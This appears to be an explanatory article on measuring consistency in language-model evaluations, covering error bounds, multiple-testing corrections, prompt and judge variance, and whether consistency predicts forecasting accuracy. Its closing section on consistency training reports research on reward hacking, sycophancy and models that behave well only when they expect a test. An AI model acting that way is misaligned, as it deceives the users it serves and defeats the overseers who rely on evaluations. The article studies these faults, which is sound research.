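If a model passes all 300 tuples, the standard error formula gives zero, which is clearly wrong. A bootstrap has the same problem, because every resample also contains 300 passes. Arawjo warns against bootstrap intervals for small samples in general.

The upper bound is the highest true violation rate at which 300 passes in a row would still be plausible. If the true rate is U, the chance of no violations in 300 independent tuples is (1 − U)³⁰⁰. This chance is 5% when U = 0.99%, so the 95% upper bound is about 1%. When there are no violations in n tuples, the bound is approximately 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) calculates that an upper bound of 0.1% takes about 2,995 cases without an error.

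The bound is weaker when tuples share base questions. If the 300 tuples come in groups of four with a correlation of 0.3 within each group, they provide about as much information as 158 independent tuples, and the bound rises to roughly 1.9%. If the tuples in each group always passed or failed together, there would be only 75 independent results, and the bound would be 3.9%.

A clean result is also weak evidence about rare failures. Kaur's *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) makes this point about tests for harmful output, and the same calculation works for violations. A clean result on 520 independent tests is about 14 times as likely if the true rate is 0.5% as if it is 1%. It is only 1.3 times as likely at 0.05% as at 0.1%, so it barely helps to distinguish those two rates.

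### Ten checks at once

Suppose a developer runs ten tests at the 5% level, one for each relation, to check whether a new version of a model is less consistent than the old one. If nothing has changed and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

There are three common corrections:

- Bonferroni divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each p-value must be at most 0.005. Yang and colleagues used this method in the medical tests.
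- Holm sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/10, the next with 0.05/9, and so on, stopping at the first that fails. Like Bonferroni, it keeps the chance of any false positive at or below 5%, but it misses fewer real effects.
- Benjamini–Hochberg finds the largest p-value that is at most 0.05 × (its rank)/10 and accepts it along with all the smaller ones. It allows some false positives but keeps their expected share among the reported findings at or below 5%, if the tests are independent or tend to err in the same direction.

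If the ten p-values are 0.001, 0.0052, 0.011, 0.018, 0.024, 0.045, 0.21, 0.38, 0.55 and 0.82, six are significant without a correction, one with Bonferroni, two with Holm and five with Benjamini–Hochberg. Holm suits decisions that a single false positive could make wrong, such as whether to block a release. Benjamini–Hochberg suits a search for relations worth investigating. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) uses it to test many series of questions about a model's preferences.

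The correction for multiple comparisons has to cover every test the developer ran, including those left out of the report. Trying three thresholds on each of ten relations, for example, makes 30 tests. Comparing two sets of runs from the same model, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* does, is a useful check on the whole analysis. If much more than 5% of the uncorrected tests are significant at the 5% level, the error bars are too narrow.

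### Prompts, judges and models

More tuples don't reduce the error from choices that affect the whole suite, such as the prompt that asks for a forecast or the model that judges the answers. If the violation rate varies between equally reasonable prompts with a standard deviation of 3 points, and sampling 200 independent tuples adds a standard error of 2.7 points, a test with one prompt has a combined standard error of √(3² + 2.7²), or 4.0 points. Using 2,000 tuples reduces it only to 3.1. Dividing the original 200 tuples among four prompts also reduces it to 3.1, because averaging over four prompts divides the variance from prompt choice by four.

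Messing found this problem in AI judges' verdicts on pairs of chatbot answers. With one judge and one prompt, the usual 95% intervals contained the average over all judges and prompts only 78% of the time once there were 2,000 pairs, because the larger sample narrowed the interval around the result of that one setup.

Several 2026 studies measured how much each choice contributes to the variance in scores. On a safety benchmark with three AI judges, Messing attributed 43.8% of the variance in the average score to the choice of judge and another 16.7% to disagreements between judges about particular answers. Prompt wording alone contributed less than 0.5%. On MMLU, which needs no judge, about 80% of the variance came from differences between questions and 2.7% from the prompts. These MMLU figures exclude one prompt that led to many cut-off answers because it didn't tell the models to answer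 with a letter. Counting the cut-off answers as wrong would have raised the prompts' share to 70%.

Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, asked 12 models for uses of a plastic bottle, with ten prompts and 100 runs of each. The prompt accounted for 36% of the variance in originality, the model for 41% and repeated runs for 11%. For the number of ideas, the shares were 4%, 51% and 34%. Some prompts gave the model a creative persona or an example to follow, so the 36% reflects more than rewording.

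In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) changed the form of questions without changing their meaning, for example by adding typos or extra spaces or by paraphrasing. These changes accounted for up to half of the variance in whether a model answered correctly. Romanou and colleagues ran each version only once, so this share includes any noise between runs, and they treat it as an upper limit.

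Too few repeats can reverse a ranking. In *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, a Qwen judge first appeared more sensitive to wording than a Gemma judge, with scores of 0.025 and 0.019. Subtracting the noise between runs changed the scores to 0.005 and 0.018. The reversal is well supported for the 50 items tested, but the interval that allows for a different choice of items just includes zero.

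Averaging over models doesn't help with mistakes they share. In *Knowledge without Wisdom*, Hardy and Kim (2026) had 16 models rate maths lessons from transcripts and compared the ratings with how much the pupils learned. The choice of model and prompt reliably accounted for only 15% of the error, and the models tended to make the same mistakes.

### What to report

Arawjo notes that only 16% of more than 400 published benchmark papers report any statistics. For a consistency suite, a useful report would include:

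- the number of tuples, base questions and runs for each relation
- the violation rate with its threshold, and the average severity, each with a standard error that allows for shared base questions
- the variance between tuples and between runs, or at least a rerun baseline
- the exact prompts, the temperature, and the models that wrote, checked and judged the tuples
- the share of violations, and of passes, that people checked and found to be correctly classified
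- the paired difference between any two models it compares, with a confidence interval
- the number of comparisons made, and any correction for it
- an upper bound wherever there were no violations
- every answer from every run, so that others can add a model later and compare it on the same tuples.

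## Whether a consistency score predicts accuracy

A tester can calculate a consistency score as soon as a model has answered, but may have to wait years to learn how accurate its forecasts were. If the score predicted accuracy, testers could pick the best forecaster straight away. Paleka and colleagues tested whether it does, using questions from 2024 whose outcomes they already knew.

The researchers built 15 forecasters from models by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, including GPT-4o, o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three sizes of Llama 3.1. Most models appeared twice, once giving only a number and once writing out their reasoning first. For each forecaster, they compared the average severity of its consistency violations with its Brier score. Lower is better for both, so a correlation near 1 means the more consistent forecasters were also more accurate.

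| Relation | Arbitrage, websites | Arbitrage, news | Frequentist, websites | Frequentist, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cond | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| CondCond | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| And | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| But | 0.20 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 | 0.61 | 0.24 |
| Consequence | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.30 |
| ExpEvidence | 0.20 | −0.11 | 0.77 | 0.06 |
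| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 | 0.67 | −0.13 |
| AndOr | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Or | 0.14 | −0.24 | 0.24 | −0.31 |
| All ten | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.85 | 0.66 |

The combined score predicted accuracy fairly well on both sets of questions, but the results for individual relations varied widely. Only And, Cond and CondCond had correlations above 0.5 in all four columns. The correlation for Negation was 0.60 on the website questions but −0.36 on the news questions, where forecasters with worse negation scores tended to be slightly more accurate.

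### How far to trust these correlations

Paleka and colleagues left out forecasters with a Brier score above 0.25, such as the smallest Llama model without reasoning, because answering 50% to every question scores better. They thought including such weak forecasters would unfairly help their case.

That leaves at most 14 forecasters. With 14 independent forecasters, the 95% confidence interval would be 0.76 to 0.97 for the correlation of 0.92, and −0.05 to 0.81 for the correlation of 0.49. The real uncertainty is larger because several forecasters share the same underlying model. The 0.92 is also the highest of 40 correlations for single relations, so it is probably inflated by chance, although Cond did well in the other columns too.

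General ability could explain much of the pattern. A stronger model misinterprets fewer questions and has learned more facts about the world, so it tends to be both more consistent and more accurate. Paleka and colleagues therefore tried predicting the Brier scores from the models' error rates on college-level questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. The correlations were 0.55 for the website questions and 0.38 for the news questions. The combined consistency scores had higher correlations on both sets, but the difference was small for the website questions (0.62 against 0.55). The researchers also had to use approximate MMLU results for their forecasters, which may have lowered the MMLU correlations.

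Even a strong correlation between consistency and accuracy across models of very different ability wouldn't show that the more consistent of two equally capable models forecasts better. It also wouldn't show that making a model more consistent makes it more accurate.

### A forecaster that knows nothing

The forecaster that answers 50% to everything passes seven of the ten relations: Negation, Paraphrase, Consequence, And, Or, AndOr and ExpEvidence. For ExpEvidence, for example, 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.5, as required. The other three relations catch it:

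| Relation | One side | Other side | Arbitrage score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cond | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.069 |
| But | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | 0.5 | 0.170 |
| CondCond | 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.185 |

A forecaster with no information looks more consistent than o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models of late 2024, on both measures. Its average score over all ten relations is 0.042, which is better than o1-mini's 0.06. It would fail 30% of the tuples, while o1-mini failed about 46% of those based on website questions.

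A real model can get part of this advantage just by giving answers closer to 50%. Suppose it gives a claim 90% and its denial 30%, for a total of 120%. If it moves both answers halfway to 50%, they become 70% and 40%, and the excess over 100% falls from 20 points to 10, although the new answers use no new information. This may be one reason the negation test predicted accuracy so poorly on the news questions.

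Adding relations makes it harder for an uninformed forecaster to pass, but not impossible. A slightly cleverer forecaster could treat every basic event as an independent, fair coin flip, giving 50% to A, 25% to "A and B", 75% to "A or B", and 50% to B given A. These answers satisfy all ten relations, but the forecaster's Brier score on the basic questions is still 0.25. Paleka and colleagues expect that a forecaster can't satisfy many different relations without a consistent model of the world. That seems right, but such a model can still produce inaccurate forecasts.

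### Correcting the forecasts by arithmetic

Paleka and colleagues also tested whether removing consistency violations improves accuracy. Their program, ArbitrageForecaster, takes a question, generates linked ones, and asks an ordinary forecaster for the probability of each. It then adjusts these probabilities to the point where the bettor from the arbitrage measure would stop trading, and returns the adjusted probability for the original question. If two wordings of a question get 50% and 60%, the program answers about 55%.

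The result isn't automatically consistent. Suppose a question gets 50%, its paraphrase 60%, and a paraphrase of that paraphrase 70%. The program moves the first answer to about 55% but the second to about 65%, because it compares each question with a different partner. Repeating the adjustment on the adjusted forecasts brings them closer together. This quickly becomes expensive: with all ten relations, the researchers estimated a cost per question of $0.02 for one round and $2,500 for four, even with the cheap GPT-4o mini. They therefore tried only a few relations. These are the results on news questions after four rounds:

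| Relation used for the adjustment | Its own severity | Average severity, all ten | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.030 | 0.185 |
| Negation | 0.036 → 0.004 | 0.046 | 0.201 |
| Paraphrase | 0.013 → 0.002 | 0.026 | 0.175 |
| Negation and Paraphrase | 0.036 → 0.003, 0.013 → 0.001 | 0.031 | 0.202 |
| ExpEvidence | 0.015 → 0.007 | 0.017 | 0.173 |

Each adjustment reduced violations of its own relation but did not reliably improve the forecasts in other respects. Adjusting for negation removed most of the negation violations, but the severity on Cond more than doubled, from 0.062 to 0.131, and the Brier score rose (lower is better). The paraphrase and ExpEvidence adjustments lowered the Brier score a little, perhaps because averaging several forecasts removes some noise.

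Arbitrage guarantees an improvement in the tuple's total logarithmic score, but not in the score of each forecast. A forecast's logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, and the bettor's profit equals the improvement in the total. In the earlier example, the program moves forecasts of 70% and 40% for two wordings of one question to 55.5%. If the event happens, the first forecast's score falls by 0.232 and the second's rises by 0.327, for a total gain of 0.095. The total gain is the same if the event doesn't happen. But a tester who scores only the first wording would see a loss whenever the event happens.

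If a model forecasts negated questions less accurately than plain ones, combining the two forecasts can give a less accurate result than using the plain question alone. The results for negation fit this explanation, though Paleka and colleagues didn't test it.

### Consistent forecasts that got worse

Yuan and colleagues give an example of the same problem. A model assigns a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least one percentage point and a 50% chance of winning by at least five. The smallest correction that makes these consistent moves both to 45%. This improves both forecasts if the true chances are 50% and 40%, but if they are 40% and 30%, it makes the first forecast, which was correct, less accurate.

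The paper compares several ways of correcting GPT-5.1's forecasts on the ForecastBench questions. Its own method trains a smaller model to read the reasoning behind all the linked forecasts and then revise the forecasts.

| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in violations of negation and partition rules |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model | −9.3% | −86% |
| Average of ten forecasts | −6.6% | −42% |
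| Nearest consistent forecasts | −2.8% | −100% |
| Language model without the training | +4.0% | −100% |

The third and fourth methods both made the forecasts perfectly consistent, so consistency alone gave no reason to prefer one over the other, but the fourth made the forecasts less accurate than leaving them unchanged. Averaging ten forecasts removed less than half of the inconsistency but improved accuracy more than either of these methods.

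Consistency and accuracy improved together in the trained model, but its training also rewarded accuracy on questions with known outcomes. When the model wasn't given the reasoning behind the forecasts, its improvement in Brier score shrank to 2.7%. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from weighing the evidence rather than from making the probabilities consistent.

### Stable answers and right answers

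*Is This Your Final Answer?* tests whether a model's answer to a factual question is more likely to be right if it stays the same when irrelevant context is added. For example, one maths problem about visitors to Buckingham Palace begins with the added sentence "Many tourists visited the ancient castle during the weekend." Sixteen models answered every question 30 times as written and 30 times with such additions. The consistency score is high if the two sets of answers are similar.

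The table shows the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score unrelated to correctness would have an AUROC of 0.5.

| Questions | Irrelevant context | Same prompt repeated | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (school maths) | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| FActScore (long factual answers) | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
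| SimpleQA (short factual answers) | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| MMLU (statistics) | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.55 |

Stability is clearly related to correctness. Adding context gave a better signal than the other methods, but repeating the unchanged prompt gave most of that signal. Paraphrasing did worse than repetition on all six sets, which the paper attributes partly to paraphrases that changed the meaning. Asking the models how confident they were was almost useless, with scores between 0.49 and 0.54.

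On many of the statistics questions, the models gave stable answers but had low accuracy, which suggests that they shared misconceptions. Adding context or repeating the questions more times won't expose a mistake that a model makes every time.

Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, tested 13 models on paraphrased questions from four question sets. They filtered out paraphrases that changed the meaning and used deterministic settings to avoid sampling noise. Rewording usually changed overall accuracy by less than five percentage points, but a model's results conflicted across wordings on up to 47% of the questions. On TruthfulQA, taking a majority vote over all the wordings changed Qwen3 1.7B's original result on 23% of the questions, but its accuracy stayed the same because the gains and losses cancelled out.

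How well these conflicts predict accuracy depends on the questions. In the published figures for GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the correlation between a model's accuracy and its share of conflicting results is −0.98. Some of this is unavoidable, since a model that is nearly always right can rarely contradict itself. On SimpleQA, the correlation is only 0.11. Qwen-2.5 7B got 0.4% of those questions right and had conflicting results on 5%, while GPT-4.1 got 38% right and had conflicting results on 30%. Qwen looked consistent because it almost always declined to answer, much as a forecaster can be consistent by always answering 50%.

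*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found a similar split by size. Among larger models, those that answered paraphrases more consistently were also more accurate, with a correlation of 0.79. Among smaller models, the correlation was −0.51. Paleka and colleagues also cite a 2023 study of paraphrases on TruthfulQA that found little or no correlation.

### Consistency as a training goal

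Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency*, want developers to train models directly for consistency. Ordinary training scores each answer separately, so it can miss faults that appear only when several answers are compared. A sycophantic model, for example, changes its answer to agree with the user, which shows only when users with different opinions ask the same question. Pres and colleagues also argue that checking whether two answers fit together is often easier than writing the right answer.

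In one version of their proposal, training maximises

L + λ × (average of φ)

where L rewards answers that match known good ones, φ is 0 for a consistent set of answers and −1 for an inconsistent one, and λ sets how much consistency counts. L is there to prevent trivial solutions. Without it, a model could learn to be so cautious that it never contradicts itself, and the forecaster that always answers 50% would be close to ideal on many relations. Pres and colleagues accept that too much consistency could make models rigid, and they don't ask for perfection.

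A more serious objection is that consistency training may entrench a model's existing faults. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) created 108 faulty models by giving open models one of four faults, then applied seven kinds of consistency training. The training generally reduced reward hacking, where a model exploits flaws in how a task is scored. With two of the methods, it did so in 80% of runs. But it usually worsened sycophancy, measured by whether a model would confirm a user's wrong answer to a simple maths problem. Depending on the method, only 12% to 42% of runs reduced sycophancy.

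Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training tends to remove faults that vary with the wording and strengthen those that don't. Their evidence is mixed. Much of the reduction in other faults also appeared when they trained models on the models' own answers without selecting for consistency. Several of the seven methods also have little to do with linked questions; one generates three answers and keeps the one to which the model assigns the highest probability. Still, the results are a good reason not to assume that consistency training is harmless.

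Pres and colleagues acknowledge the related risk that a model could follow a coherent but unsafe policy and behave well only when it expects a test. They reply that a model whose actions match its own descriptions of them should be easier to oversee. That depends on the descriptions being honest, which consistency doesn't guarantee. Paleka and colleagues warn that training a forecasting model on a fixed set of relations could teach it to satisfy the measure without forecasting better. They suggest using a second model to keep finding questions on which the first is likely to contradict itself.

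### Finding errors, ranking models and certifying answers

Consistency tests have the firmest support as a way to find errors, because this use doesn't require consistency scores to correlate with accuracy. If the questions are properly linked and the answers conflict by more than noise can explain, at least one answer is wrong. However, the violation may reveal only a small part of the error. If the probabilities given to a claim and its denial add up to g more or less than one, their squared errors must total at least g²/2, whatever the outcome. For the GPT-5.1 forecasts that Yuan and colleagues corrected, this implies an average Brier score of at least 0.012. The actual score on the original questions was 0.152, and the negation test can't detect the rest of the error.

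The evidence for using consistency scores to rank models is weaker. A score can be a useful early guide when the models differ widely in ability, especially if the test suite includes conditional questions. Testers shouldn't use it to choose between models of similar ability, or between models trained or adjusted to be consistent and models that weren't. Before relying on a score, they should check it against accuracy on similar questions with known answers. It also helps to run the same suite on a forecaster that always answers 50%, or a model that always declines, because a high score for either would show that the ranking partly rewards uninformative answers.

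The evidence doesn't support accepting an individual answer unchecked because its consistency score is high. On SimpleQA, *Is This Your Final Answer?* reports an average precision of 0.39 for picking out right answers by their consistency. If a tester accepted only answers above some consistency cutoff, on average about 39% of them would be right. The score is much better at picking out wrong answers, with an average precision of 0.94, though most answers on that set were wrong anyway. A low score is therefore a reasonable cue to have a person check the answer.
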